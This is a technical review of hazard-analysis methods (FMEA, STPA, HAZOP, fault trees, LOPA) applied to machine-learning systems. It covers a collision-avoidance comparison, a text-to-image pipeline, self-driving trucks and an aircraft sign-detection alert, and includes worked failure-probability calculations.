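Leveson and Thomas say the older methods are weak because they divide a system into separate parts or chains of events, an approach that works well if accidents start with something breaking. An FMEA leaves out hazards that involve no failure, so a fault tree that uses its rows as basic events leaves them out too. The calculated accident frequency is then too low, with no sign of the error in the calculation.

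This criticism applies more to PRA as teams often practise it than to the method itself. Once somebody has thought of a wet runway, an event tree can have a branch for it, just as the warehouse robot's had one for dust. Leveson and Thomas also object that probabilities require random failures, whereas software doesn't fail at random. Pai's definition of a model's failure probability avoids this problem by treating the inputs as random, which at Warsaw would have meant the weather.

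For that reason, some teams run a different kind of search before they build the fault tree. One workflow for nuclear plant control begins with STPA. Some engineers working on robots with learned components use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each function. Leveson and Thomas class HAZOP with the older methods because it starts with a deviation from the design. Even so, applying "late" to the thrust reversers would have been a good start at Warsaw. Neither STPA nor HAZOP produces probabilities, so the team still needs the fault tree for those.

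### One braking system, two analysts

According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has found every accident scenario that the older methods found in every comparison so far, as well as many more, at a much lower cost. In one comparison, which covered a procedure for changing altitude over the ocean, the STPA team identified 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analyses. But Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA, so they made their own comparison.

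They chose a forward collision avoidance system for cars, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't react. One controller estimates the probability of a collision, another sets the brake pressure, and a third reduces the engine's torque. The researchers worked from patents and other published descriptions. They treated object detection as a single, simple unit fed by radar, a camera and motion sensors, so the study shows little about how either method handles the errors of a trained model.

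Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA for *Hazard analysis of collision avoidance system using STPA* (2014), which judged the method effective and efficient. For the new study, Beer carried out an FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. Neither analyst had a time limit, and they roughly estimated that both analyses took about the same time. Sulaman then matched the two lists of hazards, and Beer checked the matches and added one.

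The FMEA produced 21 hazards and the STPA 22, which made 30 different hazards in total. The article's text gives 13 found by both methods, 9 only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA, but its matching table gives 11, 11 and 8. The numbers differ because two of the STPA hazards are broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 13 rows of the FMEA correspond to 11 hazards in the STPA. The article's percentages for each kind of hazard fit the table's numbers and convert to these counts:

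| Kind of hazard | Only STPA (11) | Only FMEA (8) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software error | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| System error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The columns add up to more than the number of hazards because some hazards belong to several kinds.

A team using only FMEA would have missed 11 of the 30 hazards, and a team using only STPA would have missed 8. FMEA found 13 software hazards to STPA's 16, although advocates of STPA had argued that FMEA can't identify software errors. STPA also found more hazards in the interactions between components, but only five to FMEA's three. Neither analyst found a human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input, which seems slightly odd because the system starts by warning the driver and lets the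 driver override its brakes.

STPA described causes in more detail. For a missing signal, Sulaman listed sensor failures, lost communication and delayed communication, where Beer's worksheet often has only "software defect". An analyst doing a later PRA can turn "delayed communication" into a basic event and look for data on it, but can do very little with "software defect".

The FMEA had the advantage of ranking the hazards. Beer scored severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5 and multiplied them to get a risk priority number. Three hazards tied for first place with 80 out of a possible 125. STPA had missed two of them, which were failures in switching from automatic to manual braking and back. The ranking has the usual faults of multiplied scores, but a failed handover of the brakes is plainly an important hazard to miss.

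In three of the hazards that only STPA found, the car brakes because of a false signal. The FMEA worksheet has no row for this. The 1980 standard's prompt about operating too early should have led an analyst to it, but Beer's procedure did not include that prompt. STPA always requires the analyst to consider a command given when it shouldn't be. At least part of STPA's advantage may therefore come from a good checklist, which an FMEA team could also use.

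### Whether the method or the analyst made the difference

Each method had only one analyst. Beer had about 20 years of experience in industry and Sulaman about five in research, and Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the results. According to earlier work they cite, risk analysis is so subjective that two analysts who start from the same information are unlikely to reach the same results. If so, a second FMEA by a third person would also have turned up new hazards. The study didn't include one, so nobody can tell how many of the additional hazards came from the second method and how many from the second analyst.

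The order of the analyses probably mattered less, because Beer did the second one without having seen the list from the first. Sulaman might have favoured STPA when matching the hazards, since he had already recommended it. But the article concludes that the two methods gave similar results and complement each other, which suggests that he was not biased.

The counts also depend on how finely each analyst divided the hazards. Three of the 22 STPA hazards amount to "torque will not be reduced", with separate entries for the transmission, the air and fuel supply, and the engine's off switch. Two of these are counted as found only by STPA, even though the FMEA worksheet has a row for "torque is not reduced". Bad data from the radar and camera is listed both as a hazard that only STPA found and as one that only FMEA found. Matching the lists more loosely would give a larger overlap and fewer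 than 30 hazards in total.

A longer list of hazards does not necessarily contain more real ones. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but they had no independent list of relevant hazards to compare their results with. Without such a list, an analyst can look more thorough by adding far-fetched hazards. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that experienced analysts could compile one as a benchmark for later studies.

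Some comparisons do favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* evaluates it against functional hazard analysis, which engineers also often recommend for software-intensive systems, and concludes that STPA is the better choice. This result provides little evidence about how STPA compares with FMEA, and even less about how it compares with a fault tree.

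### An image generator and its filters

Much of the evidence on systems with a learned component comes from one group of researchers, who were interested in social and ethical harms. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners who work on such harms at six companies. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then asked how it might apply to systems the person had assessed. The order of the two methods alternated between interviews.

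The participants liked the structure that both methods would bring to their work, which many described as improvised. They thought FMEA was easier to adopt but left out the social setting. STPA covered more of that setting, but they expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams. Several pointed out that product teams are rewarded for launching products, so they have little reason to do either analysis.

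Some of the participants' doubts apply directly to combining FMEA and PRA. One research scientist said that a large model's functions are spread across its internal representation with no clear boundaries, which leaves an FMEA analyst without parts to list. Another said that for some future harms nobody knows whether the probability is 10% or 90%, so an analyst would have no reliable probability to enter in a fault tree. Others asked how either method could apply to a model with no defined use, or with many. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, so the interviews are better evidence of what such companies might accept than of how many hazards each method would find.

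The group then applied both methods itself, to a text-to-image system, in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems. The lead author then carried out an FMEA and an STPA for each of three stages, taking 10 to 12 hours per analysis, and three colleagues commented on the drafts.

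| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters for prompts and images | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker using the finished tool | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The tie is weak evidence for any conclusion. The researchers describe several of the lists as incomplete, and for the training data they examined only four of the six commands in their control structure. A failure mode and an unsafe control action are also different units. One person carried out both analyses from the same material, so ideas from one could easily have carried over into the other. The researchers do not report which analysis came first or how many hazards the two lists share.

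The individual hazards are more informative. In the FMEA of the training data, the lead author considered how each of six filtering steps could do too little, too much or nothing at all. The step that removes non-English text could also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, and the finished model would then be unable to illustrate them. The same hazard came up in the STPA.

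Only the STPA identified a hazard in the way the company works. The team responsible for ethical standards might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. The training data would then still contain harmful images, even though every filter matched its specification. At the second stage, the STPA also showed that the product team never sees the results of the filter that checks finished images, so it can't learn from them.

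These are good examples of hazards without a failed component, but the FMEA missed them partly because its scope began with the first filter. If its list of steps had included "agree the requirements", the prompt about failing to operate on time would probably have led the analyst to identify the late delivery as well. Rismani and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on where the analyst draws the boundaries.

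Both analyses also treated the image model as a single unit. The researchers found it hard to break the model's architecture into components or represent it as a control structure, and left that to future work. Many of the hazards they found lie in the data, filters and people around the model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) develops STPA into PHASE, a guideline for AI systems that takes account of opaque models and uncertain capabilities.

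The researchers compared the hazards with published problems. This confirmed some, such as adult images that get past the filters, but the researchers knew of no earlier discussion of the others. Those might be real discoveries or problems that will never occur, and the researchers acknowledge that failures that haven't happened yet are hard to validate.

None of these studies includes a PRA, and no published study appears to count the hazards found by FMEA alone, by PRA alone and by both together in a system with a learned component. A fair comparison would need several teams for each method. Some teams would have to repeat an FMEA that others had already done, to measure how much a second analysis adds even when the method is the same. The comparison could also use real accidents that the analysts haven't heard about, which would avoid arguments over what counts as a hazard. Leveson and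 Thomas report that in some comparisons that used such accidents, only STPA revealed the cause, but their handbook gives no figures and refers readers to workshop presentations.

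## Self-driving trucks: failure analysis of the machine-learning pipeline

The researchers who analysed the image generator treated its model as a single unit because they found it hard to divide into parts. Engineers at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, instead divide up the work of building a model. Their method, described in *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), adapts process FMEA, a version of FMEA that the car industry uses mainly on manufacturing. In a factory, the analyst goes through steps such as welding and painting and asks how each could leave a defect in the car. In the machine-learning (ML) version, the product is the model, and the steps run from requesting data to monitoring the model in use.

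The method covers only the FMEA part of a combined analysis. It has no fault tree or event tree and doesn't produce an accident frequency.

### The eleven steps

Each step has its own list of possible failures. These are some of them, slightly reworded:

| Step | What the team does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Defines the problem and the data it needs | Requests leave out important conditions |
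| 2. Collect data | Records it with sensors or takes it from other sources | Recordings don't match the request |
| 3. Ingest data | Brings it together in one store | Lost messages leave gaps |
| 4. Validate data | Checks that it is complete and correct | Nobody notices that a lens was dirty |
| 5. Preprocess data | Cleans and rescales it | Wrong scaling distorts relationships |
| 6. Train model | Chooses an algorithm and fits it to the data | Model fits its training data too closely |
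| 7. Tune model | Adjusts the settings | Tuned model does badly on new data |
| 8. Analyze model | Studies its errors | Team relies on a single measure |
| 9. Deploy model | Moves it to the production computer | Computer has too little memory or speed |
| 10. Validate model | Tests it on unseen data | Test data don't resemble real use |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Monitors it in service | Performance declines unnoticed |

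At an online event in June 2025, recorded in Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Schmitt explained that the pipeline deploys the model before validating it because deployment, step 9, moves the model from the cloud to a processor with much less memory and computing power. The team has to reshape the model to fit, so it tests the reshaped version before releasing it into the field.

The worksheet looks much like an ordinary process FMEA, including the risk priority number (RPN). Schmitt and colleagues have filled in the columns for failure modes, causes and controls, so a development team starts with a checklist. The two example rows below are for a truck's pedestrian detector. Their causes and controls follow the paper, but the other details and the ratings are invented.

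| Heading | Data collection | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline step | 2. Collect data | 10. Validate model |
| Failure mode | Outdated training data | Misleading test result |
| Cause | Collection takes so long that the season changes | Test pictures come from the same drives as the training pictures |
| Effect | Detector trained on summer pictures misses people in winter coats; truck doesn't brake | Team releases a detector that misses more people than the test suggests; truck doesn't brake |
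| Current control | Each request specifies season, place, time of day and weather | Team collects a separate data set for validation |
| Severity × occurrence × detection | 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 | 10 × 3 × 8 = 240 |
| Recommended action | Compare the dates of the pictures with the planned period of use | Check automatically that no drive appears in both sets |

Both failures get the top severity rating because either can lead to the truck hitting someone. According to Schmitt, the FMEA of the whole system supplies the severity ratings and receives the occurrence ratings.

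The evaluation failure is particularly relevant to a PRA because it makes the test result too good without changing the model. If the detector misses 1% of people but the measured miss rate is 0.2%, an analyst who enters the measured rate in a fault tree will underestimate the probability of that basic event by a factor of five.

The occurrence ratings are hard to justify. A car factory makes thousands of welds a day and can count the bad ones, but a truck developer trains far fewer models, so a rating of 4 for outdated data can be little more than a guess. The follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), introduces rating criteria written for machine learning because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous.

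Some of the suggested controls also don't match the failures. The 2025 paper recommends an automatic search for the best settings to guard against choosing the wrong algorithm, but this search would only tune the algorithm the team had already chosen. The slides for the conference talk suggest better controls: understanding the problem, documenting the characteristics of the data, and comparing several models trained in the same way.

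### Evidence that the method works

The ML FMEA is the developer's own method. Five of the six people who wrote the 2025 paper work at Torc. The sixth, Bodo Seifert of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, had worked with the Torc team until about a year before the online event. The paper describes the method but does not test it, leaving a proof of concept to future work. At the event, Schmitt said Torc had been applying it to one of its models for several months.

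*The ML FMEA in Action* describes the method as proven in practice and presents applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. But Schmitt is the lead author of this paper too, and no independent test appears to have been published. Researchers could run one by planting known defects in a pipeline and counting how many of them different teams find with and without the worksheet.

The follow-up shows a gap in the first version. Its eleven steps did not include labelling, in which people mark the correct answers that the model learns from. Yet at the online event, a Torc engineer used labelling errors to illustrate what the method can uncover. He had seen safety analyses that simply recommended better training data, when the pictures might have been fine and the labels systematically wrong. The 2026 version adds a step for constructing the correct answers, and another at the beginning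 for defining the problem and analysing hazards of the whole system. A worksheet organised by steps can easily miss a failure in a step that nobody has listed, much as the FMEA of the image generator missed a late delivery before its first filter.

### What the standards ask for

Torc's engineers developed the method partly because they thought the standards told developers what to achieve without telling them how. Schmitt and colleagues summarise three of them as follows:

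| Document | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety | Lists FMEA "at the process level" among its methods and recommends it for training done before release, but gives little guidance |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Analyses to ensure that developers apply rigorous engineering and best practice throughout the pipeline |
| UL 4600, on the evaluation of autonomous products | Acceptable data for training and testing, robustness to variation in the data, rigorous use of safety-related tools, and an argument that testing follows best practice |

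A completed ML FMEA could serve as evidence for all three, and the 2026 paper matches the method's documents to their requirements. The analysis would show that the team had considered what could go wrong, but not how often the detector misses a person.

The presenters at the Torc event acknowledged that a team still has to do a formal hazard and risk analysis first, and that the FMEA doesn't determine how rigorous the team must be. One gave the example of a target of ten failures per billion hours for a system whose failure could be very dangerous. A team would have to derive the required image quality from that target, and the FMEA doesn't include a method for doing so.

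### Process, outputs and hardware

An FMEA of the truck's pedestrian detector could examine the process that produced the model, the model's outputs on the road, or the hardware that runs it. Wrong outputs and hardware faults can be basic events in a fault tree because they happen while the truck is driving. A mistake made earlier, while producing the model, affects the tree by changing the probability of a wrong output.

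*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), which deals with neural networks in highly automated driving, lists five ways in which a detector's output can be wrong: a miss, a false alarm, a wrong size or position, an unreliable statement of confidence, and an answer that takes too long. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) adds the wrong class, where the system detects an object but takes it for something else. For the truck, a wrong class and misplaced confidence are basic events only under certain conditions:

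| Object of the FMEA | Failure on the truck | Role in the PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Labellers leave some people unmarked | Raises the probability of a miss |
| Process | Test pictures resemble the training pictures | Makes the estimated probability too low |
| Output | Miss: detector overlooks a person | Basic event |
| Output | False alarm: detector reports a person on an empty road | Basic event in a separate tree for needless braking |
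| Output | Wrong class: detector takes a person for a signpost | Basic event if the truck treats the two differently |
| Output | Late answer: detection comes too late to brake | Basic event |
| Output | Misplaced confidence: detector is 99% sure of a wrong answer | Basic event if another part relies on the confidence |
| Hardware | Processor stops | Basic event, with a failure rate from records |
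| Hardware | Processor overheats and slows down | Raises the probability of a late answer |

*Strategy to Increase the Safety* uses "failure" only for a malfunction of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason, and notes that not every output error leads to one. Whether a miss leads to a collision depends on the other safeguards in the event tree.

The labelling error shows why the distinction matters for the arithmetic. Suppose that 1% of the people the truck must brake for are partly hidden by an open car door, and that the labellers left such people unmarked. The model learned to ignore them, so it misses 40% of them, compared with 0.6% of everybody else. Its overall probability of a miss is

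0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.006 ≈ 0.01.

With correct labels, the model might miss only 5% of the hidden people, and the total would fall to about 0.0064. If the 0.01 comes from test drives with the faulty model, it already includes every miss that the bad labels cause. An analyst who also entered the difference, 0.0035, in the fault tree as a basic event called "labelling error" would count those misses twice.

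The labelling error can still change the shape of the tree. Suppose the truck has a second detector, which uses lidar and learned from the same labels, and that it has the same miss rates. Multiplying the two overall probabilities gives 0.0001 for the chance that both miss a person. If the two detectors fail independently within each group of people, the correct figure is

0.01 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.006 × 0.006 ≈ 0.0016,

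which is about 16 times as high. The remedy is the one that worked for dust in the warehouse: a branch ahead of both detectors, here for "person partly hidden by a car door". Meeting such a person is an event on the road, and it has a frequency. The analyst would know to add the branch only if somebody had examined the labelling.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) presents an FMEA-like table for a pedestrian detector, with separate columns for the type of error, the weakness in the model (such as poor generalisation), the cause of that weakness, and the countermeasures. An analyst can take basic events from the error column and look for shared causes in the cause column. The paper also notes that different types of error affect one another. If a later filter removes most false alarms, designers can let the detector produce more of them in exchange for fewer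 misses.

No list of output errors is sure to be complete. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* suggests adding a generic "unknown failure mode" for each part and output. This entry makes the list formally complete, but nobody could assign it a well-founded probability.

### A proposal for British industry

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) combines adapted versions of HAZOP, fault trees and FMECA, which is FMEA with a ranking by criticality. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, funded the proposal, and Chambers works in its science division, but the proposal isn't HSE policy. His example is a conceptual self-driving flatbed that carries materials around a factory.

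For the HAZOP, he adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" to the traditional ones. Applying "misinterpretation" to the vehicle's sensor input brings up the possibility that the vehicle could mistake a shiny floor for open space and hit somebody. A traditional guide word such as "more" or "late" would be less likely to bring this up.

The FMECA has four rows. Misreading the surroundings ranks first, with an RPN of 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, followed by contaminated training data, with 8 × 3 × 9 = 216. The first is an output error and the second is a process failure that could cause it, so the two rows may partly describe the same accidents.

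The fault tree mixes them too. "Insufficient or biased training data" appears in two places as a lowest-level event. Chambers labels both with the same number, which correctly marks them as one shared cause. But the tree contains no probabilities, and it's unclear what probability this event could have, because the data don't become biased at random while the vehicle is driving. An analyst who isn't sure whether the data are biased could widen the distribution for the detector's miss rate.

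The proposal does include some probabilities, in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). This works like a single path through an event tree, in which every safeguard fails. In one scenario, the factory changes over time until the model no longer suits it, and the resulting navigation errors would cause a collision 0.1 times a year if nothing stopped them. The four safeguards are software that detects anomalies, a remote operator, a separate lidar system and an emergency button. Chambers gives them failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1 respectively:

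0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 collisions a year.

The target is 0.00001, so the vehicle appears ten times safer than it needs to be. But according to the worksheet, the anomaly detector could fail together with the navigation model if both learned from similar data. If it always did, there would be no safety margin. The emergency button also needs an operator to press it. If that operator were the same person who had failed to intervene remotely, the frequency would rise by another factor of ten, to ten times the target.

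Chambers correctly concludes that engineers can't assume such safeguards are independent, although his own calculation does. He also describes the case study as practical evidence for the approach. The study shows that engineers can fill in the worksheets for a system of this kind, but it can't show that the results are accurate, because the vehicle is conceptual and he left out hardware faults.

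### Whether a fixed model can have a failure rate

The target mentioned at the Torc event, ten failures per billion hours, is the limit that the car-industry standard ISO 26262 sets for random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out. Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that methods built around such failures don't suit AI at all. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits, and it appeared on a preprint server in 2026.

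Her objection starts from the difference between hardware and software failures. For hardware, engineers know what a part should do and have measured how long such parts last on average. Software failures are systematic, meaning they follow from the design and will recur until somebody changes it. Her example is a program in which two processes wrongly use the same variable at the same time. She considers it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software through random failures, and says the attempt wouldn't help uncover the design problems behind systematic ones. She also says that FMEA misses failures that emerge from the whole system because it concentrates on parts. She thinks all of this applies even more strongly to learned models, and she considers fault trees unsuitable too.

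The point about randomness has a good answer, because in Pai's definition of failure probability, only the inputs are random. A fixed model may always miss a person lying on a dark road, but the truck meets such people at unpredictable times. In Khlaaf's own example, the programming mistake is also always there, but it does harm only when the two processes happen to coincide, and engineers can estimate how often they do. Pai also builds a fault tree for an aircraft warning system, with one basic event for insufficient performance of the model and another for random hardware failures.

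This answer leaves much of the objection unanswered, because the probability is valid only for the inputs that the analyst assumed. Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions such as heat, but engineers usually know which conditions matter for a relay. For a pedestrian detector, a condition as unexpected as an open car door could matter. Khlaaf recommends describing the conditions a system is designed for before assessing its risks. That description would at least show when an estimate no longer applies.

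A failure probability also gives little information about what happens after the first accident. A mechanic can replace a relay that sticks, and the relays in other trucks are usually unaffected. But if a model fails to detect people behind car doors, every truck with that release has the same flaw, and installing a new computer that runs the same model doesn't fix it.

The probability doesn't reveal the fault in the design either. A test team that counts 20 misses in 2,000 encounters can enter a 1% miss rate in the fault tree but doesn't yet know what to fix. In the car-door example, the rate would be the same if the misses were spread evenly over all kinds of people, but relabelling the people behind car doors would then hardly help. The process FMEA could lead the team to the faulty labels. It is better here than Khlaaf's criticism suggests, because it is designed to find systematic mistakes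 in development and doesn't depend on anything failing at random.

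## An aircraft braking alert: from a system safety target to model accuracy

At the warehouse, the team measured how often its detector missed people and worked out how many collisions to expect. Aviation engineers usually work in the opposite direction, from the highest acceptable frequency of a failure down to the reliability that each part must have. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, extends this calculation to a neural network. The resulting requirement, which developers can test, is that the network may miss a sign in at most 10% of the images that contain one.

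Pai's example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches the pictures from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs. If it finds one, the system warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai's calculation covers only the alert. The design and the first safety assessment come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

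### From severity to a numerical limit

The assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or worked incorrectly. This resembles an FMEA with functions in place of parts, and it is the closest thing to an FMEA in Pai's paper, which has no table of how the camera or the network could fail.

The engineers then rated each failure by its worst credible effect. They rated a missing or false alert as minor, the category for failures that slightly reduce safety margins, slightly increase the crew's workload or cause passengers some discomfort. The limit for a minor failure is 0.001 per flight hour, or once in 1,000 hours. Aviation engineers call such a limit a quantitative safety objective.

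The alert gets this mild rating because pilots watch for signs anyway, so it helps only when they are distracted. An event tree would give the pilot a separate branch with a failure probability. Here the severity rating already accounts for the pilot, so nobody has to estimate how often pilots overlook a sign. But if the pilot's role changes, the rating has to change too. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes several versions of a similar system. Failures have minor effects while the pilot remains responsible for looking out, but a version for fully autonomous taxiing could need the strictest or second-strictest development level, depending on the type of aircraft.

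The limit of 0.001 covers everything that can go wrong with the alert, so the engineers must divide it among the causes. The original assessment allocated 0.0004 per flight to signs that the system misses because of the learned component, and Pai keeps this figure. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs on an average flight, so he halves the figure to 0.0002. He calls the result a limit per flight and also per taxi operation, but the halving makes sense only if the limit applies to each sign. Two signs at 0.0002 each give 0.0004 per flight, or 0.0001 per hour over an average flight of four hours. On this reading, missed signs can account for up to a tenth of the overall limit.

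### The corrected fault tree

In simplified form, Pai's fault tree looks like this:

```
Alert malfunctions
└─ OR
   ├─ Warning display in the cockpit malfunctions
   ├─ Random hardware failure elsewhere
   └─ Learned component gives the wrong answer
      └─ OR
         ├─ False alarm: it confirms a sign that isn't there
         └─ Missed sign: it doesn't confirm a sign that is there
```

He corrects a mistake in the earlier tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had counted only a false alert as a malfunction and treated a missing alert as a loss of the function, as if the system had been switched off. But the network can overlook a sign while the braking system and the cockpit warning system are running normally. Both kinds of failure have the same numerical limit, so the correction doesn't change the calculation that follows. It does affect what engineers can do, because a built-in test can detect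 a dead camera and tell the crew that the alert is unavailable, but it can't detect a sign that the network has overlooked.

The tree has no basic events for errors in ordinary software, such as a mistake in the logic that triggers the alert. This follows standard aviation practice, where software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Because programming errors are systematic, the guidelines concentrate on finding and correcting them. They use development assurance levels to set how thorough the development process must be, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Severity therefore determines both how often the hardware may fail and how rigorously the team must develop the software.

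This approach works because a team can reasonably aim to make an ordinary program correct for every input. It can trace each function to a requirement and fix the errors it finds. But a trained network will probably get some new images wrong even if the team does everything properly. Pai therefore gives the learned component its own basic event, whose probability follows from his definition of failure. The recommended practice for aircraft fault trees considers only hardware failures as basic events. Pai justifies departing from it by arguing that the mathematics of a fault tree works with any probability of failure.

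### From one sign to 12 images

The network judges each image separately. The processing after it collects 12 successive answers and confirms a sign if at least six of them are detections, in any order. This means that the system misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives

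P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.000047, and the other five add only about 0.000003. The total of 0.00005 is a quarter of the 0.0002 limit. The total reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

Dmitriev and colleagues had required only five detections and allowed the network to miss up to 19% of images, based on a different distribution, the Poisson. Pai considers that choice weakly justified. With those two values, his formula gives a miss rate of about one sign in 2,500, twice the limit.

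Requiring fewer detections before warning the crew makes missed signs rarer but false alarms more common. This calculation covers only missed signs, so on its own it would make a single detection the best rule. Suppose the network mistakes another object for a No Entry sign in 1% of images, and the camera delivers ten images a second. If one detection were enough, the crew would get a false alert about every ten seconds. If six out of 12 were necessary and the errors were independent, fewer than one set of 12 images in a billion would cause a false alert. Pai leaves false alarms out of the derivation by assuming that nothing near the taxiway resembles a No Entry sign, and he gives the learned component's whole allocation to missed signs. He acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

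He also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" for a set of 12 images. With p = 0.1, the average number of misses is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.04, so the ratio is

(1.2 + 1.04) / 12 ≈ 0.187.

This ratio allows at most two misses in a set of 12 images. A network that missed 10% of images at random would exceed that limit in about 11% of sets, yet the system would still confirm nearly every sign. The ratio is therefore too strict as a limit for each set, though engineers could use it as a warning.

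### Twelve images in just over a second

Everything since the binomial formula depends on misses being independent, which the design's own figures make doubtful. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared. At top taxi speed, the aircraft travels about 46 metres before the pilot brakes and another 20 before it stops. The system has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. In that time the sign grows by almost 30% in the picture, but the light, the weather and the paint on the sign stay the same.

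Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent but doesn't calculate how much difference this makes. To show the difference, the next table gives the highest miss rate per image that keeps missed signs within the limit of 0.0002, first for independent misses and then for the opposite extreme, in which the network gets either all 12 images right or all 12 wrong. Of the table's figures, only 0.124 is Pai's.

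| Detections needed out of 12 | Permitted miss rate, independent misses | Permitted miss rate, all 12 images alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.0002 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.0002 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.0002 |

In the first row, the system misses a sign only if the network misses it in all 12 images. If the misses are independent, p¹² = 0.0002 and p ≈ 0.49, so the network may miss the sign in almost half of the images. If the network instead either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the extra images don't help, and it may miss only one image in 5,000. For the rule with six detections, the permitted miss rates under these two assumptions differ by a factor of about 600.

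If misses are independent, the requirement also hardly depends on the safety target. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the limit is one in a billion per flight hour, a million times stricter than for a minor failure. If the limit per sign fell by the same factor, the formula would still allow the network to miss 1.6% of images. Such a requirement would be hard to defend for an aircraft that taxis without a pilot.

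The truth lies between the two extremes. Suppose that on 1% of approaches to a sign, low sun shines into the camera and the network misses 70% of the images. On all other approaches it misses 9.4%, so the average is still 10%.

| How the misses are distributed | Images missed | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 0.00005 | A quarter of it |
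| 70% of images in low sun, 9.4% otherwise | 10% | 0.0088 | 44 times |
| All 12 images for one sign in ten | 10% | 0.1 | 500 times |

All three networks meet the requirement for single images, but only the first meets the limit for signs. In the second case, low sun has the same effect as dust did in the warehouse. It accounts for only 7% of the missed images but more than 99% of the missed signs. The limit would be met only if such low sun occurred on no more than about one approach in 6,000.

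Pai defends the assumption in two ways. First, he uses it only to set the requirements, which the team must later check with realistic, dependent images. This is fair, and such a check would expose the second and third networks in the table. Second, he argues that random misses lie between the behaviour of a perfect network and that of a network that is always wrong, so requirements derived from them describe the tolerable worst case. This is less convincing because, as the table shows, a network with independent misses is far from the worst of those that miss 10% of images. A team could train a network until it met the 10% requirement and discover only in the final tests that the system misses far too many signs.

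An FMEA of the sign detector could reveal this earlier, especially if the team added a column for how long each cause lasts. Some rows might be:

| Cause of a miss | How long it lasts | Images affected |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical noise in one image | A tenth of a second | One |
| Water drop on the lens | Seconds or minutes | Most or all of the 12 |
| Low sun | The whole approach | Most or all of the 12 |
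| Faded sign | Until somebody repaints it | Most or all of the 12, for every aircraft that passes |

The rule of six detections out of 12 protects well against the noise but hardly at all against the other three. The team could then give low sun its own branch ahead of the detector, with a separate accuracy requirement. Pai assumes that the camera works normally and transmits the scene faithfully, which excludes the water drop.

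### What the developers would have to test

The final requirement, a miss rate of at most 10%, is the same as a recall of at least 90%. Recall is the share of real signs that the network finds, and machine-learning developers already use it as a standard measure of a detector. The team has to measure it on images that the network hasn't seen in training and that represent the airports, weather and light in which the system will operate.

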